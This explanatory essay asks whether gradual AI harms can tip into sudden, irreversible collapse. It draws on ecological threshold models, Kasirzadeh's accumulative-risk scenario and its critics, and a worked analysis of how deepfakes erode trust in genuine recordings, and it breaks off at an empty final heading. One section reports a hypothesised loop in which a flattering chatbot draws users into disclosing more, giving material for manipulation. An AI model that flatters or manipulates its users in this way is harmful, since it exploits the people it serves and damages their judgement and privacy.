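# Tipping points in AI harm: whether gradual damage can become sudden and irreversible

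## What a tipping point is and when a gradual harm can have one

A tipping point is a level of pressure at which a small further change moves a system into a different state that then sustains itself. The idea comes from the mathematics of systems that change over time. Ecologists and climate scientists have applied it most, to lakes that turn murky, coral reefs and ice sheets, and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since borrowed it for harms to society. Most of the trends that worry them look gradual today, such as more fake video in circulation, more people getting their answers from chatbots, and more banks and hospitals relying on the same few AI models.

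These appear to be use-proportional harms, which rise roughly in step with how much people use a technology. Such harm can be large, but it builds gradually enough for people to respond. A country whose fraud losses grow by a tenth each year can measure the trend, change the law, and find out whether the change worked before the losses get much worse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University expect AI to leave time for this kind of response. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes their view that AI's transformative effects on the economy and society "will be slow (on the timescale of decades)".

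Lakes and pastures usually reach their tipping points under slow pressure, so an AI harm that builds slowly may also have one. If harm stays in proportion to use, a slow rise in use gives society time to adapt, but if the harm has a threshold, the same rise can cause no alarm until the system fails. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) uses the term "accumulative risk" for the most sweeping version of this worry, in which small AI-driven disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes an unrecoverable collapse. Whether a particular AI harm has a threshold depends on how that harm works, and ecologists' models show what to look for.

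### Four shapes of harm

Harm can respond to pressure in roughly four ways, and the difference shows mainly when the pressure comes off again.

In the simplest case, harm grows in proportion to its cause. If doubling the number of scam calls with cloned voices roughly doubles the number of victims, then halving the calls roughly halves the damage.

Harm can also increase steeply but remain reversible. A complaints office that can answer 1,000 letters a day has no backlog when it receives 900. If people start writing complaints with AI and the office receives 1,100 a day, the backlog grows by 100 letters a day, and after a year the office looks beyond recovery. But the backlog doesn't cause more letters to arrive, so once the daily number falls back to 900, the office can answer 100 old letters a day until the backlog is gone.

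After a system passes a tipping point, the pressure on it must fall well below the level that caused the collapse before the system recovers. This is called hysteresis. One of the four textbook models in *No warning for slow transitions*, a study of warning signs in ecology, is a lake that loses nutrients to its sediment as long as little fertiliser washes in. Past a threshold, the oxygen level drops, the sediment releases its nutrients back into the water, and the lake turns green and stays green. If farmers then cut their runoff to just under the old threshold, the lake will not improve, because the sediment keeps releasing nutrients.

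Permanent harm remains however far the pressure is reduced. Another model in the same study covers a population that hunters drive to extinction, after which even a complete ban on hunting brings no animals back. But permanence and suddenness are separate properties. A region can lose its native species one at a time, in strict proportion to the amount of land farmed, and each loss is still permanent. A wide range of damage falls between a lake that needs decades of clean water to recover and a species that is extinct. People could undo this damage with enough money or effort, and claims that a harm is "irreversible" often refer to it.

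While pressure is still rising, a steep but reversible harm and a tipping harm can look the same on a chart. The backlog and the lake both get much worse over a short stretch. Telling them apart requires knowing what drives the decline.

### The overgrazed pasture

The drivers are reinforcing and damping feedbacks. In a reinforcing feedback, a change causes more change in the same direction, as when savers hear that a bank is short of cash and withdraw their money, which leaves it with even less. In a damping feedback, a change causes a response that counteracts it, as when a wheat shortage raises the price and farmers plant more. Nearly every system of interest has both, and whether it has a tipping point depends on which is stronger and under what conditions.

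The standard worked example is a pasture with animals on it. *Slow Recovery from Local Disturbances*, a study of how ecosystems lose resilience, traces the model to the ecologists Noy-Meir and May, who used it for overgrazed dry land and for overexploited resources generally. With commonly used values the equation is:

dx/dt = x(1 − x/10) − c·x²/(1 + x²)

Here x is the amount of vegetation and dx/dt is how fast it changes. The first term is growth. Plants grow freely when sparse, but growth slows to zero as x nears 10, the most the land can carry. The second term is what the animals eat. The grazing pressure, c, is the most they could eat if food were unlimited, so it roughly represents the size of the herd. *Monitoring resilience in bursts*, which uses the same model, explains that the second term is curved because the animals have trouble finding scarce plants and can digest only so much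 when plants are plentiful.

As c rises slowly from 1, vegetation declines gently from about 8.9 to about 4.8, then drops to about 0.4 when c passes about 2.60. Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, simulated this run with small random disturbances, raising c in a straight line from 1 to about 2.68 over 1,000 steps. The collapse came at around step 970, and until then an observer who watched only the amount of vegetation would have seen a pasture in mild decline.

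Setting growth equal to grazing and solving for x gives the levels at which vegetation can stay constant. The figures below are illustrative calculations from the equation, not data from a real field.

| Grazing pressure c | Dense state | Dividing line | Sparse state | Largest sudden loss the dense state survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8.9 | none | none | any loss short of bare soil |
| 1.8 | 7.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 6.4 |
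| 2.0 | 7.3 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 5.3 |
| 2.5 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| 2.6 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2.7 | none | none | 0.4 | no dense state left |

Over a wide middle range of grazing, a pasture can settle into either dense or sparse vegetation with the same size of herd. Ecologists call these alternative stable states. Which one the pasture is in depends on its history. Vegetation above a dividing line grows back to the dense state, and vegetation below it shrinks to the sparse one.

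Dividing both terms by x gives growth and loss per unit of vegetation, which shows the two feedbacks. Growth per unit is 1 − x/10, so each unit of vegetation lost adds 0.10 to the growth rate of what remains, because the surviving plants have more room. This is the damping feedback. The reinforcing feedback comes from loss per unit, c·x/(1 + x²), which rises as x falls for any x above 1, because the herd eats nearly as much as before from fewer plants. At c = 2, with vegetation at 7.3, a further small loss raises loss per unit at a rate of only about 0.035, against 0.10 for growth, so the pasture recovers. As c rises and vegetation thins, the two rates get closer, and at c ≈ 2.604 and x ≈ 4.8 both are 0.10. If c rises further, there is no dense state for the vegetation to return to, and it declines until it is so sparse that the animals can hardly find it.

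If the owner then takes animals off the land, lowering c to 2.5, or even to 2.0, does not restore the dense vegetation. The dense state exists again at those levels, but the vegetation is below the dividing line and grazing keeps it there. Recovery starts only when c falls below about 1.79, which is 31 per cent under the level that caused the collapse, and the vegetation then climbs to about 7.7. This gap between 2.60 and 1.79 is the hysteresis. In the model, the owner could also restore the vegetation by reseeding the field. At c = 2, raising vegetation from 0.7 to anything above 2 would let it grow to 7.3 with the herd unchanged.

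The last column of the table shows resilience, the largest shock a system can take and still return to its former state. Between c = 2.0 and c = 2.6, the visible vegetation falls by less than a third, from 7.3 to 5.0, while the loss it can survive falls by more than 90%. A system can therefore look fairly healthy and have almost no resilience left. Ecologists have tried to detect this loss of resilience from outside, for example by timing how long a system takes to recover from small shocks.

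The pasture example shows how a threshold can arise, but it is weak evidence that any given system has one. Dakos and colleagues chose parameter values that resemble those in the literature and did not fit them to any actual case. They used simulated data partly because few real records show such transitions, and most of those lack clear evidence that the jump was of this kind. If evidence is this scarce for lakes and grassland, where researchers can count plants and weigh nutrients, claims about tipping points in public trust or institutional competence start with even less support.

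### Three ways to tip

*Parameter shifts for nonautonomous systems in low dimension* (2015), a mathematical paper, notes that there seems to be no universally accepted rigorous definition of a tipping point. It adds that the usual candidate, a critical level of pressure at which a stable state disappears, leaves out two kinds of sudden change that researchers also call tipping. The Global Systems Institute's *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* (2025), a survey by 160 authors published by the University of Exeter, defines a tipping point more loosely as a threshold beyond which a change becomes self-perpetuating and hard to reverse, with substantial and widespread effects. This looser definition covers all three mechanisms that Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues distinguish in *Tipping points in open systems* (2011), and each mechanism calls for a different remedy.

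*Slow pressure* worsens conditions little by little until the state the system was in no longer exists. The pasture at c = 2.604 is the model case. A real candidate, according to the Global Systems Institute, is the level of warming that would start an irreversible melt of the Greenland or Antarctic ice. If the pressure passes the critical level and stays there, the outcome is the same no matter how fast the pressure arrived. Prevention means keeping the pressure under that level.

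A *random shock* can push a system over the dividing line even when average conditions stay within bounds. A marine heatwave can do this to an already stressed coral reef that might have tolerated the average temperature. In the pasture at c = 2.5, the field would recover from a drought that killed 2 units of vegetation, but not from one that killed 2.5 units. In a second simulation by Dakos and colleagues, with larger random disturbances, the vegetation temporarily entered the overgrazed state more and more often as the transition approached. Keeping the average pressure below the critical level does not prevent this kind of tipping, but it helps to increase the system's resilience, meaning its distance from the line.

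A system can tip because conditions change too fast for it to follow. The Atlantic circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north, appears sensitive to the speed of warming as well as the amount, so rapid warming could shut it down before temperature reaches any critical level.

Ashwin and colleagues explain the too-fast case with a simple model. Changing conditions move a system's healthy resting point at a steady speed r, and a force pulls the system after it with strength m, so the system trails behind by a distance r/m. If the pull stops working beyond a distance R, the system keeps up only if r/m is less than R. For example, if the pull is 0.5 per year and the limit is 3 units (both invented numbers), a drift of 1 unit a year leaves the system 2 units behind, which is safe. A drift of 2 units a year would carry it 4 units behind, past the limit. The conditions may end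 up in exactly the same place in both cases, and no level of pressure along the way is dangerous by itself.

Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues (2023), in *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems*, argue that this mechanism deserves far more attention than it gets, since people now change the conditions of climate, infrastructure and economies very quickly. They show it in models of a predator-prey population, an ocean current and a power grid. Their argument seems to fit AI well, given how fast the technology spreads, but speed is not enough. The pasture cannot tip in this way as the herd grows. If c jumps overnight from 1 to 2.5, the vegetation still stands at 8.9, far above the dividing line of 3.7, and it settles at 5.8. *Parameter shifts for nonautonomous systems in low dimension* contains proofs that, in systems with a single variable, some arrangements of stable states rule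 out irreversible tipping of this kind, while others allow it for certain shifts. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the change must move the dividing line past the point where the system now stands. Someone who holds that society cannot keep up with AI would have to identify the safe state that is moving and show that a position that is safe now would become unsafe after the change.

The same paper adds two complications. First, a system can cross a critical level and still avoid collapse if the pressure comes back down quickly compared with the system's own pace. For example, a herd that pushes c to 2.7 does no lasting harm if the owner cuts c to 2.0 while more than 2 units of vegetation remain. The Global Systems Institute makes the same point about slow-moving parts of the climate and stresses that the chance to do this is brief. Second, in some systems a very fast reversal can itself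 cause the collapse, because the system fails to keep up with the change. Removing a harmful technology overnight is therefore not automatically the safe choice where people have arranged their work around it.

Ashwin and colleagues point out that real cases can mix these mechanisms. Slow pressure can move a system closer to the dividing line, and an ordinary bad year can then push it across. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will spread slowly, that is strong evidence against tipping by excessive speed. It is much weaker evidence against tipping by slow pressure, or by a shock to a society that slow pressure has already weakened.

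### What a claim of tipping has to show

The pasture example suggests that anyone who claims an AI harm has a tipping point should name the reinforcing feedback, show that it is stronger than the damping forces, and show what prevents a return to the earlier state.

Naming the feedback means describing how the damage causes more of the same damage. Harm that grows only because more people use AI is proportional to use and involves no such loop. In the pasture, thinner vegetation leaves each plant more heavily grazed, which thins the vegetation further. An AI harm would need an equally concrete loop, such as a decline in some skill or institution that pushes people to rely on AI more, which causes further decline. The Global Systems Institute lists political polarisation, unrest and conflict as social changes that self-amplifying feedback could drive past a threshold, so the argument is not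 limited to natural systems.

A reinforcing feedback does not guarantee a tipping point, as the pasture equation shows. Suppose the land can carry 5 units of vegetation instead of 10, and the animals behave as before. The reinforcing loop is still there, but each unit of vegetation lost now adds 0.20 to the growth rate of the rest, and the grazing burden never rises fast enough to match this damping. A 10 per cent rise in grazing, from c = 1.45 to c = 1.60, cuts the vegetation by 60 per cent, from 2.5 to 1.0. This loss is fully reversible, because the vegetation returns to 2.5 by the same path if c falls back to 1.45. The equation has a tipping point only when the land can carry more than about 5.2 units. Since a small difference in the strength of the damping can determine whether a steep harm is reversible or has a tipping point, a verbal account of a vicious circle is not enough to tell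 which it is.

Society has damping forces that a pasture lacks, because people respond to harm. People who lose money to a cloned voice learn to hang up and call back. Companies that suffer an outage look for a second supplier, and legislators act on scandals. People can also act on a forecast, before any damage has occurred. These responses make a social threshold harder to reach than the pasture analogy implies, but they take time, and some of them depend on things that AI might weaken, such as a shared view of what happened. The strength of the damping should therefore be estimated case by case, preferably from measurements of how people did respond.

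Arguments about AI most easily skip the question of whether a system recovers once the pressure on it eases. For a tipping point, something must keep the system in its bad state after that. In the pasture, the herd keeps sparse vegetation sparse at levels of grazing that dense vegetation would easily withstand. In the lake, nutrients stored in the mud do the same for the polluted state. Nothing does this in the complaints office, so its backlog is not a tipping point, however long it gets. A social equivalent might be the loss of the people who knew how to do the work, or a rule whose beneficiaries now have the power to protect it.

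The test applies to thresholds that a society reaches through accumulated use. Some AI harms come instead from a new capability and can occur the first time anyone uses it. In December 2026, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, in mathematics that had been flawed all along. The amount of everyday AI use has little effect on harms of this type, which depend on what the strongest model can do, who has access to it, and how quickly defenders can replace whatever it breaks. A new capability may also be the shock that pushes an already weakened system over its dividing line. The outcome then depends on both the size of the shock and how much resilience earlier, gradual use had left.

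## The argument that ordinary AI harms could add up to collapse

An existential risk is one that could kill off humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Most writing on existential risk from AI describes a single event, usually one in which a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, causes such a catastrophe within a short time. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, calls this the decisive hypothesis. Her main example is the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised. A machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible takes over the world's resources and eliminates the people in its way.

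In her accumulative hypothesis, the same outcome occurs without a superintelligence. The damage that ordinary AI systems do in one part of society worsens the damage in others, until society collapses from a shock it could once have absorbed. The pasture model shows that such a sequence is possible, but not that AI harms follow it.

### From a small fault to a collapse

Kasirzadeh describes the sequence in four steps drawn from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another. It begins with a perturbation, such as a software bug in one AI model. The fault then spreads to other systems that depend on that model, much as one trading error can set off a chain of automated trades. Next, the damage compounds, because one AI system's mistake becomes another's input or because an effect feeds back to its source and amplifies it. Finally, the whole system crosses a threshold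 and changes state. She compares this catastrophic transition to a glass shattering under rising pressure.

Whether there is a tipping point depends mostly on whether the harms compound, because a tipping point needs at least one reinforcing feedback. In her clearest example, a government uses AI to watch its citizens, they resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions. There is also an economic feedback, in which the gains from AI go mainly to people who already have the means to adapt, widening the gap between them and everyone else.

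Kasirzadeh illustrates how the steps could fit together with a thought experiment set in 2040, "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, fakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack infrastructure. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and the United States and China lead rival blocs with separate technology and finance.

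Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash markets that were already unstable, and the crash leads to riots. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make more errors as conditions change. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

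### Which links have support

Some links in this story rest on evidence from outside it, and others are there because the story needs them.

| Link | Support that Kasirzadeh gives | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes many separate harms | Research on deepfakes, government spyware and AI that designs toxic compounds | Argued from real cases |
| The harms become severe by 2040 | Figures for jobs and wealth that belong to the story | Stipulated |
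| Failures spread between linked systems | Network theory, past blackouts, automated trading | Argued by analogy |
| Accumulated harm makes society less able to recover | A few loops, such as surveillance and resistance | Partly argued, without measurements |
| The attack leads to riots and war | The story itself | Stipulated |
| Society may never recover | The tight connections of the modern world | Argued only briefly |

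The trigger is also a poor choice. She hypothesizes that a modest disturbance could destroy a weakened society, but a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy one. A regional blackout would have been a better test. To isolate the effect of accumulation using the three-continent attack, one would have to imagine it in two versions of 2040, one with the MISTER harms and one without, and explain why only the first fails to recover.

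The story also includes almost nothing that slows the escalation. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh's feedbacks only reinforce the risk, and that her society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička makes the same objection to gradual disempowerment, a related scenario in which people slowly lose influence over their institutions. This slightly overstates the problem, because Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and mentions in a footnote that negative feedback can contain an escalating process up to a point. But in the 2040 story itself, the countermeasures fail. A universal basic income, for instance, falls short because companies resist the taxes to pay for it.

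Jedlička's evidence for damping is historical. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. These cases show that people resist disruptive technology, but they are weaker evidence that resistance limits harm, since Jedlička concedes that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct effect. Jedlička also expects that fear of advanced AI could cause a sudden, possibly violent break in society before the technology arrives. Such a backlash would slow AI down but would also be a new shock.

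Kasirzadeh leaves the value of the critical thresholds outside the scope of her paper. She also lists as unsolved how different feedback loops interact, which warning signals would show that a threshold was near, and how to calculate the combined effect of many small risks. These gaps matter because a reinforcing loop can exist without a tipping point, as it does in a pasture with poorer soil. Until someone estimates the strength of the loops in society, her argument cannot establish whether a threshold exists or how close it is. She concludes only that there is "no inherent reason" to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, which could be true even if both are very unlikely.

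### Two objections she answers

Civilisations have collapsed before, and humanity neither died out nor lost the ability to build new ones. Kasirzadeh replies that past societies were far less connected than today's, citing COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains around the world. This is good evidence that a shock can travel fast and far, but little evidence that the damage would be permanent. The pandemic is an awkward example of lasting damage because trade and travel resumed.

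Other writers treat the speed of harm and its permanence as separate questions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a global catastrophe, treats severe disruption as a weaker claim than permanent collapse. The MISTER story mostly supports the weaker claim. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter that adopts Kasirzadeh's distinction, cites an earlier argument that unrecoverable collapse is possible but extremely unlikely.

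Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that the model is too complex to use, because nobody could track or predict the combined effect of many small disruptions. She answers that the complexity is real, so a simple model such as the paperclip maximiser gives a false picture, and that regulators could monitor critical thresholds and compounding effects. She is right that a simple model can be misleading. But regulators would need thresholds and warning signals that she has not yet specified, so for now her reply is a research plan.

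### Serious, but probably not existential

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI's effects on society to take decades, respond to Kasirzadeh in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They agree that attention should move from a sudden AI takeover to slower social damage, and they list inequality, concentration of power, loss of social trust, a declining free press and mass surveillance among the likely harms. They think AI amplifies existing instabilities, and they compare it to the Industrial Revolution, which brought rapid growth of cities, harsh working conditions and exploitation.

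They differ from Kasirzadeh on both the cause and the outcome. They observe that her account still depends largely on attackers, whereas their concern is "simply about the current path of capitalism". They think these harms are unlikely to be existential but still extremely serious. They offer little argument for "unlikely", and they describe the essay as stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition. But Kasirzadeh bears more of the burden of proof, because anyone who claims that a collapse would be permanent has to explain why recovery would fail.

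Their remedy is resilience, which they define as the capacity of a system to deal with harm. They sort the policies that would build it into four groups:

- Protecting the foundations of democracy, such as the free press and fair labour markets.
- Building the capacity to respond, for example through more technical expertise in government and more research on AI risks.
- Defences that help whatever AI turns out to be, such as early warning systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and protection for whistleblowers.
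- Spreading AI and its oversight more widely, through open models, competition and several regulators instead of one.

They hope for broad agreement on the first three groups. The fourth is riskier because, as they acknowledge, it could make a superintelligence harder to control.

In a later guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that they had presented resilience mainly as a defence against catastrophes and should have been clearer that it also matters for "more diffuse risks". They also stressed that social effects are hard to predict. AI companions and the delusions some people develop in long chatbot conversations had surprised most observers, while the election manipulation many had predicted had not appeared by the time they wrote.

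They went further in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. They concede that the transition to AI will not be smooth by default, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended against AI-assisted cyberattacks. They add that attackers can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI, so slow adoption offers no protection against the kind of trigger Kasirzadeh imagines. They say governments have neglected resilience because it requires legislators, agencies and local bodies to act together over years, which the US federal government is bad at.

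Narayanan and Kapoor, like Kasirzadeh, treat society's resilience as decisive, but the two sides disagree about whether society can build it faster than AI wears it down. Neither side has measured how quickly either happens. If AI damages the press and public institutions, that is a problem for resilience as a remedy, because they are some of the means of building it.

### A collapse without a warning accident

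Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to criticize a model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. They describe four "survival stories", or ways humanity might escape destruction by AI. In one, technical limits prevent anyone from building sufficiently powerful systems. In another, people ban the research, perhaps after a frightening accident. In the other two, AI systems turn out to have acceptable goals, or people manage to control them. In this model, humanity survives if any one of these stories comes true.

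Vredenburgh points out that a technical limit on AI capabilities would remove the danger only if the danger comes from very powerful AI. If it comes from ordinary AI used throughout banks, ministries and armies, the danger would remain, because the systems already in use could continue to weaken those institutions.

Vredenburgh's model case is a financial crisis, which no single powerful bank causes. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so individual failures stayed small and regulators saw no reason to tighten the rules. Then reserves fell so low that the system could no longer absorb a shock. A frightening accident may come too late to serve as a warning, because small failures remain harmless until the threshold is near. Vredenburgh suggests borrowing the stress tests that central banks now use, which estimate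 how a bank would cope with a sudden shock.

This example supports the accumulative hypothesis better than the MISTER story does, because gradual weakening led to sudden failure in a real social system. But governments and central banks have repaired financial systems after crises, at great cost, so the example supports the idea of a threshold and not of permanent collapse.

Vredenburgh also explains why the precautionary principle may not work. Under this principle, decision-makers should avoid policies with a high enough likelihood of very serious harm, but applying it to one decision at a time permits almost everything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new deployment of AI adds an independent 1-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe. No regulator would block a useful hospital system over such a risk, yet 10,000 deployments together carry a risk of about 9.5%. The principle does not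 specify whether to judge the single deployment or all 10,000, and she doubts that politicians will consider the cumulative risk over the longer term.

### Attempts to extend the idea in 2026

In March 2026 Thomä and Caldecott published a report for the University of Oxford's sustainable finance group and its partner, Theia Finance Labs, on what they call Silicon Boundaries. They took the idea from planetary boundaries, the limits environmental scientists have proposed on pressures such as carbon dioxide and freshwater use. A Silicon Boundary is a threshold at which the contribution of AI and related technologies to instability in society outweighs their benefits. They write that crossing one can set off abrupt and sometimes irreversible change.

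The report names over thirty boundaries in nine categories: information, social cohesion, politics, economic participation, health, security, finance, rights and the environment. It gives no threshold for any of them. One diagram shows 1.5°C for global warming but has question marks instead of values for screen time and computing power. By December 2026 the project's web page, the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *Silicon Boundaries*, listed 45 boundaries, and the team was still "defining workable thresholds". The report states that it assumes safe boundaries exist.

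The definition also combines a tipping point with the point where costs overtake benefits, and the two need not coincide. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that using an amount u of some technology brings benefits of 10√u and harm of 2u. Harm overtakes benefits at u = 25, but nothing sudden happens there, and benefits exceed harm again if use returns to u = 24. Regulators would have good reason to care about such a point, but passing it briefly would do no lasting damage.

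Thomä acknowledges a further difference from climate science. In the launch statement, the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (2026), he says that the thresholds move with safeguards, available alternatives and society's response. The stronger the institutions, the further away the thresholds are. This is reasonable, since the pasture's threshold also depends on how much vegetation the land can carry. But it makes the framework hard to test unless its defenders specify in advance what moves a threshold and by how much. Otherwise, if a society passes a supposed threshold unharmed, they can reply that the threshold had moved.

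In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, a position paper from October 2026, Li, Jiang and Liu look at a much smaller scale, that of one person having many conversations with a chatbot. They argue that safety tests mostly check single answers and so miss harm that builds up through answers that are each acceptable. They draw on research such as Brady and colleagues (2021), who found that people who received approval for expressing outrage on social media expressed more of it later.

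The main example is a possible feedback loop. A chatbot that flatters its user encourages them to come back and disclose more, which gives the chatbot, or the company behind it, more material for manipulation. Memory between sessions could strengthen the loop, since details from separate conversations add up to a revealing profile.

Li and his co-authors present this as a mechanism to test, and the experiments they cite support only parts of it. Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that using a flattering chatbot for three weeks affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world social contact. Fang and colleagues (2025) assigned people to different kinds of chatbot use for four weeks and found that the kind assigned had no significant effect. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but they may have used it more because they were already struggling.

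Even a complete loop of this kind would only describe harm to individual users. If a million people each went through it separately, the total harm would be a million times as large but still proportional to use. For society to have a threshold, one person's changed behaviour would also have to make the same change more likely in others.

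## How fake recordings could destroy trust in real ones

How much a video proves depends on how many people film real events, how many make fakes and how many check whether recordings are genuine. Large numbers of fakes could therefore harm even people who never see one, by making the genuine recordings they rely on weaker evidence.

Most of what people know about public events comes from testimony, meaning that somebody told them. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, Rini (2020), a philosopher at York University, argues that audio and video recordings serve as an "epistemic backstop" for testimony. Recordings sometimes correct false testimony. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, but he resigned within weeks of having to hand over a tape from his own office on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. Recordings also deter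 lies, because anyone who describes a public event knows that a phone or security camera may have captured it. Rini thinks this deterrence matters more than the corrections, and it affects even the many statements that nobody checks.

Deepfakes are recordings that AI fabricates or alters so that people appear to do or say things they never did. They threaten trust in real recordings even when they fool no one. In *Deep Fakes*, the legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2019) pointed out that a guilty person can dismiss a genuine recording as fake because people know that fakes exist. They called this benefit the liar's dividend. It grows as the public learns about deepfakes, even through honest warnings. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) uses the term "synthetic doubt" for the same problem in court, where the possibility of fakery becomes a reason to exclude, delay or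 re-test a genuine file.

### How much a video proves

Suppose that one in ten bribery accusations against politicians is true, that half of the true ones come with a genuine video, and that 0.1% of the false ones come with a fake. (These numbers are invented.) Out of 10,000 accusations, the 1,000 true ones produce 500 genuine videos and the 9,000 false ones produce 9 fakes, so someone who sees a video should be about 98% sure that the bribe took place. If 10% of false accusations come with a fake, there are 900 fakes and the same 500 genuine videos, and the viewer should be only about 36% sure.

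This is a large loss but not a tipping point. Each additional fake lowers confidence a little, and if fakes become rare again, confidence returns to 98% in the same small steps.

However, viewers don't know the true rate of fakes and have to guess it. If the real rate is 0.1% and the public believes it is 10%, people will be 36% confident that a video is real when they should be 98% confident. The liar's dividend depends on the public's guess, so it can grow faster than the number of fakes.

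### When disbelief reduces the supply of real recordings

The decline in trust could become self-reinforcing if disbelief discourages people from recording real events or verifying the footage. A witness who films soldiers takes a risk, and a newsroom has to pay staff to check where and when a clip was shot. If audiences don't believe the footage anyway, some witnesses and newsrooms will stop. Then there will be fewer real videos, fakes will make up a larger share of the total, and audiences will have even less reason to believe what they see. Chesney and Citron foresaw part of this when they warned that newsrooms might hesitate to report real events quickly for fear that the evidence would turn out to be fake.

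Suppose the share of true accusations backed by a genuine video falls to 10%, while 10% of false accusations are still backed by a fake. There are now 100 genuine videos and 900 fakes, so a viewer who sees a video should still be only 10% confident that the accusation is true, the same as before seeing it.

Even so, this loop does not always create a threshold. If honest recording declines in proportion to belief, trust falls faster than before but still recovers along the same path when fakes become less common. A threshold appears if honest recording drops more abruptly as belief falls. In the table below, newsrooms and witnesses record at full effort as long as belief in a video is at least 50%, and cut back to a fifth of that effort when it is lower.

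| Fakes per 100 false accusations | Belief in a video at full effort | Belief in a video at reduced effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | 92% | Trust recovers |
| 1 | 85% | 53% | Trust recovers |
| 2 | 74% | 36% | Either state lasts |
| 5 | 53% | 18% | Either state lasts |
| 6 | 48% | 16% | Trust collapses |
| 10 | 36% | 10% | Trust collapses |

Here trust collapses once fakes exceed about 5.6 per 100 false accusations and returns only when they fall below about 1.1, the same hysteresis as in the pasture. But this result depends on everyone cutting back at the same point. Real newsrooms can bear different amounts of disbelief, so the response would be more gradual, and phones and security cameras will keep filming whatever audiences think, because it costs almost nothing. Checking recordings costs more, so it is more likely to collapse.

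Distrust may also reduce the supply of fakes, because forgers who want to fool people gain little once nobody trusts video. But this effect is limited, since some fakes work without being believed. Rini cites a Reddit user who asked in 2018 for a fake sexual video of the Chechen leader Ramzan Kadyrov, reasoning that everyone would know it was fake but it would ruin his reputation anyway. Some propagandists flood a country with contradictory clips so that people will stop trusting any source.

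A similar loop can occur in the used-car market. *A Market for Lemons?* (2024) recounts how the economist George Akerlof imagined a market where buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones, or "lemons". Suppose a good car is worth $10,000 to a buyer and $8,000 to its owner, and a lemon is worth $4,000 to a buyer. Buyers offer the average value. If a fifth of the cars are lemons, the average is $8,800, and owners of good cars are willing to sell. If two fifths are lemons, it is $7,600, so owners of good cars keep them, only lemons remain, and the price drops to $4,000. For recordings, belief corresponds to the price, and honest witnesses and newsrooms correspond to the owners of good cars.

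Few formal models of this kind deal with recordings. The closest is *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026), which models academic journals. A journal's endorsement is worth more to an author when more of the papers it endorses are genuine. As cheap AI-written papers pass review, the endorsement loses value, some serious authors stop submitting, and the genuine share falls again. Bichler and Gopal prove that if there is a state in which serious authors submit when such papers are few, it disappears abruptly once they reach a finite level, and that the collapsed state is stable. They extend the model to app stores and marketplace quality badges, and a newsroom that verifies footage does a similar job. Nobody appears to have fitted such a model to newsrooms, so the level of fakes at which they would tip is unknown.

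*Modeling Misinformation as a Commons Problem* (2026) is closer to the media case. It simulates trust as a shared stock that affects how credible people find what they see. When the modellers held the stock fixed, the correlation between trust and credibility almost vanished. This shows that the feedback loop matters in the simulation, but it is little evidence of how strong the loop is in any actual society. In *Epistemic Destabilization*, Singh (2025) proposes a threshold at which claims arrive faster than people can check them. Such an overload resembles the backlog in the complaints office unless it also wears out the checkers. Singh assumes that it does, but analyses no data.

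*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026), which simulates a market for AI agents, suggests that one way to protect trust is to verify claims and penalize false ones. Half the providers began by investing in real reliability. When buyers could not verify advertisements, that share fell to nearly zero within a few rounds. With verification and a penalty one and a half times the gain from overclaiming, the share settled at 58%. The market switched from bad to good as the penalty passed the gain. Penalties are harder to apply to makers of deepfakes, who, as Chesney and Citron note, can hide their identity or live where the courts cannot reach them.

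### What could keep trust from collapsing

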